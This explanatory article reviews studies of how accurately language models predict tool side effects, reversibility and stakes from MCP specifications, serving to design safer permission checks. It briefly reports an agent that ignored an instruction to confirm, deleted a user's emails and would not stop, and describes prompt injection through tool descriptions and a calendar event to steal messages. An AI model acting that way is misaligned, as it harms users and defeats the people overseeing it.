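# How accurately language models predict a tool's side effects and reversibility from its specification

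## What a model is asked to predict about a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads from an outside system or acts on it, for example by looking up the weather, sending an email, or deleting a file. The model does not normally see the tool's code. Before the first call, it usually has only the tool's specification: a name, a short plain-language description, and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. The model, or a second model that supervises it, has to work out from the specification what a call would do.

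The model's prediction about a tool decides which calls need a person's approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when told to. Yan built a permission system in which a language model reads each tool's specification and sorts the tool by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. A program between the agent and the tool then applies the user's rule for that consequence, so if the model sorts a tool wrongly, the program applies the wrong rule.

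### One specification, read closely

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside systems. A server offers tools, and a client, the application in which the model runs, asks the server for a list of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter on tools in the July 2026 revision of the standard, sets the format. Each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, and may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, which are the developer's own declarations about how the tool behaves. Here is an invented calendar tool in that format, without annotations:

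```json
{
  "name": "cancel_event",
  "description": "Cancel an event on the user's calendar",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of the event"
      },
      "notify_guests": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Whether to email the guests"
      }
    },
    "required": ["event_id"]
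  }
}
```

A reader can tell from the verb that a call changes the calendar, but very little else is certain. The cancelled event may stay in a trash folder for a month or be permanently deleted at once. The argument `notify_guests` is optional and has no stated default, so a call that omits it may or may not email everyone on the guest list. An `event_id` could refer to one meeting or to a weekly series that runs for years. A second call with the same identifier might do nothing or might send the guests a second notice. These uncertainties matter more if the event is a hospital appointment than if it is a lunch.

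A human reader fills these gaps from experience with other calendars, and a language model has to fill them from whatever its training data contained about calendar software. A guess that fits most calendars can be wrong for this server.

### Three separate questions

The most basic question is whether a tool is read-only or mutating. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the protocol's C# software kit, defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system and has no side effects beyond the computing resources it uses. Any other tool is mutating.

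A model may also have to predict whether anyone can undo or remedy a mutating tool's change. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built EffectWorld, a simulated office and a simulated shop, to train small models on this distinction. Each tool has one of four effects. A pure tool only computes from its arguments, such as by turning "next Friday" into a date. A read tool looks at the system's state without changing it. A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving an event. A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

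Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read the message. In the mailbox itself, the call only adds an item to the sent folder, which looks as harmless as adding a task to a list, but they classify calls by consequence rather than mechanism. They also class deleting an event as destructive, which is correct in a simulated world whose rules they wrote. A real calendar with a trash folder would need a different label, and the `cancel_event` specification above has no information on whether a cancelled event can be restored.

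A model may also be asked to predict a third property, the stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong call could do. Yan gives the example of a tool that reads a bank record. It changes nothing, but the data is sensitive, and a read by the wrong person can do more damage than many writes. Yan therefore labels tools separately by type of action and by sensitivity of data. A third label, externality, records whether the action stays within the user's own environment or also affects other people, money or the physical world.

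An irreversible action can be trivial, such as permanently deleting an empty draft. EffectWorld classes changing the delivery address on an expensive order as a correctable write, but an agent that enters the wrong address can correct it only until the parcel ships.

Designers of agent systems classify tools' effects in different ways. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, gives each tool a mode (read, write or commit) and a separate risk level from low to critical, which keeps stakes separate from side effects and reversibility. But the commit mode covers effects that are "irreversible or cross-scope", and the example is publishing content to all of a company's stores, which the company can often reverse by unpublishing it. The same tool can therefore be correctly labelled "commit" in one scheme and a correctable write in another. Comparing two studies' results requires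 first checking how each defined its categories.

A tool is idempotent if calling it a second time with the same arguments changes nothing further. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that an action can be idempotent but irreversible, such as cancelling an order, or easy to reverse but not idempotent, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Idempotence matters most when a call times out and the agent must decide whether to try again.

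### The protocol's four hints

A developer who publishes a tool through MCP can answer some of these questions in advance with optional annotations, which the protocol added in its March 2025 revision. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour, and each of these is a yes-or-no value with a default that clients should assume if the developer omits it.

| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing | What a client might do with it |
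|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads and changes no state | False | Skip the confirmation dialog if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive updates, as opposed to purely additive ones | True | Show a warning first if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside entities, as web search does | True | Treat the output as possibly untrusted if true |

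The defaults are cautious, so clients should assume that a tool with no annotations changes state, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. The hints about destructiveness and repetition matter mainly when the tool is not read-only.

Only one of the three questions has a closely matching hint. `destructiveHint` is related to reversibility, but it distinguishes destructive updates from additive ones. On a literal reading, a tool that sends email makes an additive update, so its developer could set the hint to false, whereas Kovalenko and Redchych give the same tool their most severe label. Conversely, a tool that moves files into a recoverable trash folder could be marked destructive even though its effect is reversible. No hint covers stakes. The bank-record tool would properly carry `readOnlyHint: true`, so a client that automatically approves every read-only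 tool would approve it.

The hints are also advisory, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog recounts the debate behind this rule. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the review, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the protocol treats every annotation as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. The protocol does not prevent a server from declaring a tool read-only and then deleting the user's files. For real guarantees, the post recommends controls outside the model, such as sandboxes and restrictions on network access.

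A client often has no declaration it can rely on, and many servers ship without annotations. Even when annotations exist, they may never reach the model. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the first models they trained received only the tool's name, description and parameters. A language model's own reading of the specification could fill this gap.

Classifying a tool from its name and description only partly solves the problem of unreliable hints, because the same server supplies all three. Yan notes that no central authority verifies that names and descriptions fully describe what a tool does. A malicious developer can give a harmful tool a harmless name or put instructions for the classifying model in the description, so a model can misjudge a tool even when it reads the specification correctly.

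### What a tool can do and what one call does

The standard's examples include a tool called `execute_sql`, described as "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner" (SQL is the usual language for database commands, and Spanner is a database service). Its arguments are a region and a query. Depending on the query, a call might read last month's orders or delete a table and everything in it. Even a careful specification can't determine which will happen, because the agent has not yet written the query.

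A tool-level judgement concerns the tool's general capability, and the sensible convention is to describe the worst it can do, so `execute_sql` is mutating and destructive. A call-level judgement concerns one call with its arguments filled in, so the `execute_sql` query for last month's orders is read-only. Yan's classifier works at tool level. It labels each tool when the system discovers it, stores the label, and never looks at a call's arguments.

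The worst-case convention can cause unnecessary requests for confirmation. In *SEP-1862*, a proposal to amend the protocol, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of `manage_files`, a tool that can read, write and delete. Its developer must mark it destructive, so a client that follows the hint asks for confirmation even when the agent is only opening a file. Morrow proposes that the client send the tool's name and intended arguments to the server before the call, and that the server return annotations for that operation alone. If the action were "read", the server would mark the operation read-only and not destructive. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets the agenda of the group that discusses such changes, the proposal was still a draft in April 2026, and it was an open question whether annotations that change from one call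 to the next belong in the protocol.

EffectWorld connects tool-level and call-level judgements by declaring a footprint for each tool. The footprint is a pattern that describes the resources the tool reads and writes, with slots for the arguments. For example, the footprint of the tool that updates an event covers only the event whose identifier fills the slot. If the identifier is unknown, a wildcard fills the slot and the footprint covers every event in the calendar. A tool-level judgement is then a call-level judgement with no arguments filled in.

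The distinction between what a tool can do and what one call does also affects scoring. Suppose a model labels `execute_sql` as mutating, and researchers check the label by running one query that changes nothing. They would mark the label wrong even though it describes the tool correctly, and they would accept a read-only label that is dangerously wrong.

Neither level covers risks that come from combining tools, because a tool's specification doesn't list the other tools in the session. The protocol's blog post gives the example of a tool that searches a user's emails, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the session also has a tool that brings in text from strangers and a tool that can send data out, an attacker can use the combination to steal private messages, because language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions hidden in what they read.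 Researchers have demonstrated such an attack using the description of a calendar event.

### Missed effects and false alarms

A model can make two kinds of error when it labels a tool. In a missed effect, it gives a tool that changes or risks something a milder label than it should. In a false alarm, it labels a harmless tool as mutating, irreversible or high-stakes. Yan explains that a missed effect may let a dangerous call get past the rule that should have stopped it, whereas a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary prompt or a blocked call.

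False alarms also do harm, though more slowly. Morrow writes that over-broad labels lead to needless confirmation dialogs and to models avoiding tools marked destructive. Yan cites earlier research on people who get so many prompts that they approve them without reading, at which point the prompts no longer protect anyone from the calls that do need checking.

A single accuracy figure hides which kind of error a model makes. Take an invented test with 100 tools, of which 20 are mutating and 80 are read-only, and three invented models:

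| Invented model | Missed effects | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 mutating tools | 0 of 80 read-only tools | 90% |
| B | 0 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 90% |
| C, which labels everything read-only | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy. If a client runs every tool labelled read-only without asking, model A's labels cause it to run half of the mutating tools without asking. Model B's labels prevent this, but 10 of its 30 warnings are needless. Model C scores 80% despite having learned nothing about tools.

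Accuracy also moves with the make-up of the test set. Write *p* for the share of mutating tools in the set, *m* for the share of those that the model misses, and *f* for the share of read-only tools on which it raises a false alarm. Then:

accuracy = 1 − (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Model A has error rates of *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0, so it scores 90% when a fifth of the tools are mutating. When half are mutating, it scores 75% and model B rises to about 94%, although neither model has changed. The two error rates are therefore more useful than the total score, which should be reported with the mix of tools.

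Even the two rates count all missed effects equally, though a client that deletes a calendar without asking makes a worse mistake than one that creates a calendar entry without asking. A model's stated confidence could help if it were lower for the tools that the model gets wrong.

All of these rates depend on a reference label, the answer that a study treats as correct. Labels can come from people who read the same specification as the model and write down their answers. Yan's three annotators did this without running the tools or looking at their source code. Researchers can also design an answer key by writing the tools themselves and fixing each effect in advance, as in EffectWorld. A third method is to run the tool and compare the system's state before and after the call, which is called a state diff.

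The meaning of a score depends on whether the correct answers come from human readers, a designed key, or running the code. Agreement with human readers shows that the model interprets the specification as people do, but both may be wrong about the code. A designed key avoids this problem, but only for tools invented for the test. Running the code shows what actually changed, but only for the arguments the researchers tried.

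## Tests against people who read the same specification

Yan tested the permission system's classifying model by comparing its labels with those of people who had read the same text. The corpus contains the developer-written name, description and input schema of 538 tools from 36 MCP servers. Yan picked 120 of these tools for the test, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and three annotators independently labelled all 120. A language model helped organise the corpus but supplied none of the reference labels, because Yan did not want to score one model against another's answers.

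### What the annotators labelled

Each tool received labels for action type, data sensitivity and externality. Action type has ten options, and a tool can have several: read or search, create, modify or manage, delete, send, spend, execute, control something physical, handle credentials or identity, and other. Data sensitivity records whether the tool handles health, credential or identity, financial, location or personal-communication data. Externality records whether the tool has effects beyond the user's environment. The labels follow the worst-case convention for tool-level judgements, so they describe the strongest capability that the text indicates.

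Action type usually shows whether a tool is read-only, because a tool labelled only "read or search" should not change outside state. Data sensitivity and externality are relevant to the stakes. No label records whether an action is reversible. "Delete" comes closest, but it covers both recoverable and permanent deletion.

A human label for reversibility might have been a poor standard for judging a model anyway, because people often disagree about it. In *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), whose categories Yan adapted, 16 annotators labeled the consequences of actions in phone apps, working from the sequence of screens and a plain-language description of the action. They agreed on idempotency about 96% of the time, on impact on other people 77.9% of the time, and on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and questions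 with more answer options tend to produce less agreement, but 55.5% is still low for a reference label.

Yan's annotators agreed much more closely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that can handle sets of labels, was 0.88 for action type. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for single labels, was 0.89 for data sensitivity and externality. Both measures discount the agreement that would arise by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For kappa the formula is:

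kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If externality has two values and each applies to half of the tools, annotators who guessed would agree half of the time, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean that the annotators agreed on about 94% of tools. With a less even split, chance agreement is higher, so the same kappa would mean that they agreed on more tools. The specification was therefore usually enough for careful readers to reach the same answer.

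### Two ways to score a list of actions

The classifier was claude-sonnet-5, a model from Anthropic. Its prompt contained the same category definitions that the annotators used, but no labelled examples. Yan used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the instructions, then froze them and tested the model on the other 100.

On those 100 unseen tools, the model's action labels reached 69.0% exact-set agreement and 90.0% main-action agreement. Exact-set agreement requires the model's complete set of action labels to match the annotators' set. Main-action agreement requires only the main label to match and ignores missing or extra secondary labels. The model also matched the annotators on data sensitivity for 77.8% of tools and on externality for 86.9%. (These two percentages correspond to 77 and 86 tools out of 99, so one tool probably had no score on either label.)

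The calendar tool `cancel_event` shows how the two measures can give different results. Suppose the annotators gave it the main label "delete" and the secondary label "send", because its `notify_guests` argument can email the guests. Suppose also that the user's rules are to ask before deleting and never to send. When several rules match, Yan's system applies the most restrictive one. The table shows four hypothetical model answers, each with the main label first.

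| Model's answer | Exact-set | Main-action | What happens to a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete, send | Correct | Correct | The system blocks it |
| delete | Wrong | Correct | The user gets a prompt and may approve it |
| delete, send, spend | Wrong | Correct | The system blocks it |
| modify, send | Wrong | Wrong | The system blocks it |

The answer "delete" is correct on main-action agreement, but it is the only one of the four that would allow the call despite the user's rule against sending. The answer "modify, send" is wrong on both measures but would still block the call. Main-action agreement can therefore count an answer as correct when it omits a dangerous side effect. Exact-set agreement penalises a harmless extra label as heavily as a missing one.

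With 100 tools, the figures are also imprecise. The standard 95% interval is about 59% to 77% for 69 correct answers out of 100, and about 83% to 94% for 90 correct answers. These intervals cover only the chance variation in drawing tools from a similar pool. Yan's pool was deliberately harder than average, and Yan describes the test set as challenging rather than representative.

The model matched the annotators' consensus on externality 86.9% of the time, while the annotators probably agreed with one another about 94% of the time. The comparison is rough, since it assumes that the label has two values and compares agreement with a consensus to agreement between pairs of people. But it suggests that unclear specifications account for only part of the model's errors, because people who read the same specifications and definitions agreed on some answers that the model missed.

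While building the reference labels, Yan also ran a language model separately. It matched the annotators' consensus on the main action for 95.8% of tools, on data sensitivity for 85.7% and on externality for 86.6%. Yan calls this model only "an independently run LLM" and does not present it as the classifier in the permission system, whose main-action agreement was 90.0%, both on the 100 unseen tools and on all 120.

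### What the model gains over simpler methods

Yan also ran three simpler methods on all 120 tools. Keyword matching looks for particular action words in the tool's name or description. The scope method imitates OAuth, a standard that apps use to request broad access to an account, such as "read" or "write". It assigns each tool to a read, write or admin scope and gives it that scope's action labels. The nearest-neighbour method converts each tool's text into a list of numbers, finds the most similar other tool, and copies that tool's human labels.

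| Method | Exact-set agreement | Main-action agreement | Tools with the right main action but a wrong set |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-5 | 72.5% | 90.0% | 21 of 120 |
| Keyword matching | 43.3% | 78.3% | 42 of 120 |
| Broad scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% | 71 of 120 |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.3% | 45.8% | 3 of 120 |

The model's 72.5% includes the 20 tools that Yan used to refine the prompt. By subtraction, the model got the exact set right for 18 of those 20, compared with 69 of the 100 unseen tools, so 69.0% is the better estimate of how it would do on new tools.

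The model found the right main action for 108 tools, and keyword matching found it for 94. The gain is modest, probably because developers tend to put the main action in the tool's name. It is much larger for complete sets of labels, where the model matched the annotators on 87 tools and keyword matching on 52. Secondary effects often appear outside the name. For example, the specification of `cancel_event` mentions email only in the description of an argument, which Yan's keyword method does not search. Yan reports that all three simpler methods missed consequences that a reader can find only by interpreting the description and the schema together.

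The scope method does badly on exact sets because its categories are too broad. A tool that only creates calendar entries gets the same labels as every other tool in the "write" scope. Nearest neighbour fails because tools with almost identical descriptions can have different consequences, such as one that creates events and one that deletes them. It also had only 119 other tools to copy from, and a larger labelled collection might have given it closer matches.

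Rules based on wording miss even more in a larger collection. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to find destructive tools in the code of 1,000 MCP servers by checking the tools' verbs, descriptions, annotations and confirmation code. In 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, the program missed 83% of the destructive ones. It never found some of these in the code, so the tools' wording explains only part of the gap.

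Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, pose a similar problem because changing a single option can make a harmless command dangerous. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (2024) describes a neural network trained on real commands from production systems. On highly dangerous commands, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, was 22% higher than that of existing methods. The network learned from examples and saw each command in full, whereas Yan's model had no examples in its prompt and never saw the arguments of a call.

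### Where the model's errors fall

Yan's article lists no individual misclassified tools, so the types of error can only be inferred from the scores. The clearest type is a wrong set of secondary effects. The model failed to predict the exact set of effects for 31 of the 100 unseen tools, but it got the main action right for 21 of those 31. Some of these errors are extra labels, which cause false alarms, and others are omissions. When Yan simulated a rule blocking one type of action, omissions let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped.

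Sensitive reads are a second likely type. Data sensitivity had the lower agreement of the two single labels, with the model labelling about 22 of 99 tools differently from the consensus. Verbs such as "get" and "search" offer little help, since they apply equally to weather reports and medical records. Yan's corpus also has more developer and database tools than many consumer products would. Whether a database query tool is sensitive depends on what the customer stores in the database, which the specification may not mention. The published score doesn't show whether the model tended to overrate or underrate sensitivity. Underrating matters most when a tool only reads, because the action label would not trigger a warning either.

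The remaining 10 exact-set errors had the wrong main action. Vague verbs such as "manage", "process" or "sync" are a plausible cause because they can fit several of Yan's action types, although Yan does not attribute the errors to them. The categories "modify or manage" and "execute" are also broad. In a separate check, the model repeatedly classified ten tools that Yan had picked as difficult, and its action labels varied for five of them.

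About 13 of 99 tools had the wrong externality label, possibly because it is hard to decide whose environment a change affects. For example, a tool that edits a shared document changes the user's file and also what colleagues see when they open it. Readers who consider only the user will label the tool differently from those who also consider the colleagues.

Some of the action errors would disappear if the model only had to classify tools as read-only or mutating. A model that chooses "create" where the annotators chose "modify" gets the action type wrong but still correctly predicts a change. Every exact match is also correct on this simpler question, so the model was right about at least 69 of the 100 unseen tools, and probably many more. Yan reports neither the actual number nor how many of the tools were read-only, so a reader cannot calculate the rates of missed effects and false alarms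 on that question.

### Tests with other categories and more information

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a larger project, provides a second comparison with human readers. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, to sort 177,436 MCP tools into three classes. Perception tools gather information, reasoning tools plan or calculate, and action tools directly change the outside environment. The prompt contained the tool's name, description and input schema, and a summary of the server's documentation. It also listed 11 subcategories, gave four worked examples, and let the model answer "None" if the class was unclear.

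To check the results, the researchers recruited people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning. Eight labelled a random sample of 100 tools, and six labelled a random sample of 100 servers. They chose their labels without seeing the model's. This is a stricter test than asking them to approve or reject the model's labels, because people who see a plausible answer first are more inclined to accept it.

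The human labels matched the model's three-way classification for 81% of tools, and the kappa across the participants was 0.7. When the class matched, the subcategory matched 85% of the time, so both matched for about 69% of tools. Yan's exact-set figure is also 69%, but it measures something different, because Yan's set can contain several actions and this scheme allows only one subcategory per tool.

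The 81% doesn't measure accuracy on the read-only question. The scheme places memory tools under reasoning, although a tool that saves a note for later changes stored data. It places logging in under action, although a login may not change the user's data. The researchers also used a model to extract the tools from each server's documentation page, so the wording may differ from what an agent receives when it connects to the server. Yan worked from the text that agents see.

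Agreement was lower on whether a server gives access to an open environment, such as the web, or a constrained one, such as a single company's service. This distinction is close to what MCP's `openWorldHint` declares. Human labels matched the model's for 72% of servers, with a kappa of only 0.3. When people disagree with one another this much, a mismatch between a person and the model is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

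claude-sonnet-5 scored 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81%, but the two tests differ too much to show that claude-sonnet-5 reads tool specifications better. Yan selected difficult tools, while the other researchers sampled at random. The categories, prompts and number of annotators also differed. Yan's annotators agreed more closely with one another, which by itself makes a high score easier to reach.

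In a further comparison, Yao and colleagues let models read each tool's source code as well. They gave a written guide to two models, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Google's gemini-4-argon, which decided whether each tool was destructive. The researchers defined a destructive tool as one that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, settled disagreements. The models also recorded what confirmation, if any, each tool required before it ran.

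Two people then labelled 60 of the same tools without seeing the models' answers and settled their differences by discussion. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and the models agreed with them on 51 of those (kappa 0.75). In all five disagreements, the models called a tool destructive when the people judged its action reversible or harmless. The people and models agreed on the type of confirmation for 58 of the 60 tools (kappa 0.96).

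The gap between these two results suggests that access to code removes only part of the difficulty. A tool's code shows whether it asks for confirmation, but deciding whether its effect is bad enough to call destructive is partly a judgement about consequences, and people and models set that threshold slightly differently. The models missed no effects, which is encouraging, but the sample had only 56 tools. The researchers' program had already flagged these tools as possibly destructive, so the sample could not show whether the models overlook danger in tools with innocent-looking names.

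### When the text misleads both readers

Yan's annotators did not guess at behaviour that the specification left out, so their labels reflect only what the text suggests. For example, a tool called `get_report`, described as "Retrieve the monthly report", might also mark the report as read and notify its author. The annotators would label the tool "read", and a model that gave the same answer would be scored as correct. An agent relying on that label would send a notification that nobody had approved.

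Such gaps exist in real servers. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) lists undeclared side effects, such as unexpected file writes, as one way a tool's description can differ from its code. Adding more annotators would not reveal these effects, because they would all read the same incomplete description.

A model can also be marked wrong for a correct prediction. It may recognise a well-known service from its training data and know, for example, that the service's "archive" function permanently removes items after a month. If the specification mentions only archiving, the annotators have no reason to label the tool "delete", so the model's "delete" label counts as an error. Yan's scores can't distinguish this case from an ordinary false alarm.

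Yan's test also used only ordinary specifications. A deliberately misleading description could fool both the annotators and the model, and the agreement score would stay high.

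## Experiments that vary the documentation and the model

Yan gave the classifier each tool's whole specification and used a single model in the permission system, so the scores don't show how much the name, description and schema each contributed, or how much worse an older or smaller model would have done. To measure this, researchers have to add the text in steps and run several models at each step. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) did this with 100 invented tools and a designed answer key.

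### What a tool contract contains

An agent that sees 100 tools at once often picks the wrong one. Babu and Iyer want a program to hide every tool except the one that the task needs next. To do this, the program needs a record for each tool, which they call a contract. It lists the tool's preconditions (what must be in place before it runs) and effects (what it supplies afterwards), gives a risk label such as low, medium or high, and may include an estimate of cost. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event requires an event identifier, produces an updated event, and has a high risk label because it changes something outside the agent. Writing contracts by hand for thousands of tools is slow, so the experiment tests whether language models can write them.

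In a contract, an "effect" is a variable in the agent's record of the task that a call fills in. The term comes from automated planning, a branch of AI that describes each action by the conditions it needs and the conditions it brings about. A calendar search is read-only, but it still has an effect in this sense because it gives the agent an event identifier. A contract for `cancel_event` would include the emails to guests only if the benchmark had a variable for them.

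A high effect score therefore means that a model knows what a tool contributes to the next step of a task, not that it foresees harm to the outside world. Only the risk label covers how much is at stake, and no field records whether a change can be undone.

The 100 tools cover calendars, email and documents, along with tools from other areas that no task needs. Some are near-duplicates of useful tools, and others are tempting but premature at the point where an agent might call them. Models from three families (Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama) wrote a contract for each tool from one of these sets of evidence:

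- the tool's name alone
- the name and description
- the name, description and schema, including a schema for the tool's output
- all of that plus short documentation
- execution traces, which are logs of calls to the tool
- documentation and traces together

A program then mapped the models' wording onto a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" and its synonyms counted as the same variable. The schema condition gives models more information than real tools often provide, because an output schema is optional in MCP.

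### Precision, recall and F1

A contract can list several preconditions, and a model may get only some of them right. For example, the key for an invented tool, `invite_guest`, might list two preconditions, an event identifier and the guest's email address, while a model lists both and adds a calendar identifier.

- Precision is the share of the model's items that are in the key. Here it is 2/3.
- Recall is the share of the key's items that the model found. Here it is 2/2, or 1.
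- F1 combines the two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.80.

A model that listed only the event identifier would have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 is 1 only when the model lists everything in the key and nothing else.

Like accuracy, F1 does not show which kind of error a model makes. Babu and Iyer measured precision and recall separately but report only F1 in their averages.

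### What each layer of text added

The table gives average scores across models. Risk accuracy is the share of tools with the right risk label, and the last column is the share of contracts that matched the key exactly.

| Text the model saw | Precondition F1 | Effect F1 | Risk accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
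| Name, description and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| All of these and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Adding the schema made the model's predictions of preconditions almost perfect, probably because a schema that requires an `event_id` lists the identifier the tool needs, and the model only has to copy it. The description had not helped with this, probably because a phrase such as "update an event" leaves out what the caller must already have.

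Names alone gave an effect F1 of 0.86, and adding the description did not improve it. The benchmark's names are tidier than many real ones, though. Other research also suggests that models rely heavily on names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a test in which researchers garbled a few letters in tools' names and left the descriptions intact. The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B picked the right tool fell from 58.1% to 37.1%, and the rate for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 56.2% to 34.8%. Picking a tool is a different task from predicting its effects, but if models depend on names in the same way for both, an accurate description may not correct a misleading name.

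Risk accuracy rose only from 0.63 to 0.67 when the models saw the description, and stayed there with the schema and the documentation. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 0.33, but always giving the most common label could score much higher. Babu and Iyer don't publish the mix of labels, so it is hard to judge how good 0.67 is. They also don't publish the direction of the errors, so the rates of missed effects and false alarms are unknown.

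The score may be flat because the documentation doesn't contain the answer. Babu and Iyer write that risk depends on what the user intends, what permissions the agent has and what the organisation's policy is, and a tool's documentation covers none of these. The models and the answer key may also have defined the risk levels differently, since the paper gives no rule for separating low, medium and high. It rates updating a calendar event as high, whereas Kovalenko and Redchych treat moving an event as a correctable write. A model that rated the update "medium" would have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

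These explanations suggest different remedies. If the models only lacked a definition, a rule in the prompt would raise the score. Yan's prompt did contain the annotators' own definitions. If the information is missing from the text about the tools, no prompt will help much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it varied the text about the tools and not the instructions about risk.

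What a tool does to data seems much easier to predict from its specification. In *AEGIS*, Priya, Taylor and Araujo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 sort 937 real tool definitions by whether the tool retrieves, transforms or deletes data. Its labels matched human labels for 97.4% of the tools, but the hints in the prompt came from the same 937 tools.

### Why documentation lowered the effect score

Models predicted effects less well after reading more about the tools. Babu and Iyer give an example that explains at least part of this drop. Several models wrote that the benchmark's calendar search tool produces a list of events. The answer key lists an event identifier instead, because the tools that read or update an event need one.

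Both answers are reasonable, since a list of events normally includes their identifiers. But the scoring program treats "list of events" and "event identifier" as different variables. If the answer key contains only the identifier and the model gives only the list, precision and recall are both 0 for that tool.

The documentation probably made this kind of mismatch more likely. A model that sees only a name has to guess what the tool supplies and may guess what a later step would use. A model that has read the documentation tends to repeat its description of the output, which is written for human readers. Babu and Iyer don't test this explanation, but they accept that the correct label depends on the level of detail and that their answer key is specific to the benchmark. Some of the fall from 0.86 to 0.77 is therefore a disagreement about wording and not a failure to understand the tool.

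Execution traces remove the ambiguity. Each trace records the task's state before a call, the arguments, the output, and the state afterwards. If an event identifier is absent before the search and present after it, the trace shows that the search supplied it. Given both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a precondition F1 of 1.00 and an effect F1 of 0.98, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.00 and 0.99. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) also determines a call's effects by comparing the states before and after it.

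These scores are less impressive than they look because the model only had to copy the changes in state from the traces, much as it had copied the preconditions from the schema. The traces came from the same simulated environment as the key, mostly from logs of tasks completed correctly, so they already expressed those changes in the key's variables. Logs of a real service would be messier and would omit anything that didn't occur during logging.

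Even with this help, only 77% of Opus 4.8's contracts and 74% of Sonnet 4.6's matched the key exactly. An effect F1 of 0.98 across 100 tools means that only a few effect lists were wrong, so most of Opus's other failures were probably in the risk label, or in the optional cost estimate if the researchers counted it. A log shows what a call changed, but to assign the risk label the model still has to judge how much the change matters.

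### Two models with the same text

The models differ in ways the averages don't show. Babu and Iyer compare some of the models in a second test, which uses 102 tasks with known correct sequences of calls, 283 steps in all. At each step, a program uses a model's contracts to decide which tool to show, and the researchers check whether it is the right one. No agent acts during the test, so an agent's mistakes can't affect the result.

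The counts below follow from the published percentages. The program never showed more than one tool at a time.

| Source of the contracts | Right tool shown | No tool shown | Wrong tool shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, documentation | 238 steps (84.1%) | 22 (7.8%) | 23 (8.1%) |
| Llama 3.3, documentation | 171 steps (60.4%) | 0 | 112 (39.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, traces | 283 steps (100%) | 0 | 0 |

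Both models scored exactly the same with the schema as with the documentation, so the extra prose made no difference here.

The models also failed in different ways. Opus's contracts were sometimes so strict that the program hid every tool, which would have left the agent stuck. Llama's contracts always left the agent a tool, but it was the wrong one at two out of five steps. A wrong tool is worse than no tool if it sends or deletes something, because the agent may well call it instead of stopping to ask for help.

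The 24-point gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.3 come from different companies, which trained them on different data, and Llama 3.3 is much older. It has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of size), while Anthropic doesn't publish a figure for Opus.

The 283 steps aren't independent either. If a model gets the contract for the calendar search wrong, the program fails at the next step of every task that begins with that search, so a few bad contracts could produce most of the gap.

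Babu and Iyer don't compare two Claude models of the same generation with documentation alone, which would be a cleaner test. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both scored 100% with documentation and traces together, so those scores don't show which is more accurate.

Babu and Iyer also ran agents on the 102 tasks. Averaged over four models, the agents succeeded 77.5% of the time when they saw all 100 tools, 99.0% with the key's contracts, and 98.0% with the contracts that Opus wrote from documentation and traces. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 because it failed almost every task even with the key's contracts, apparently because of how it formatted its calls.

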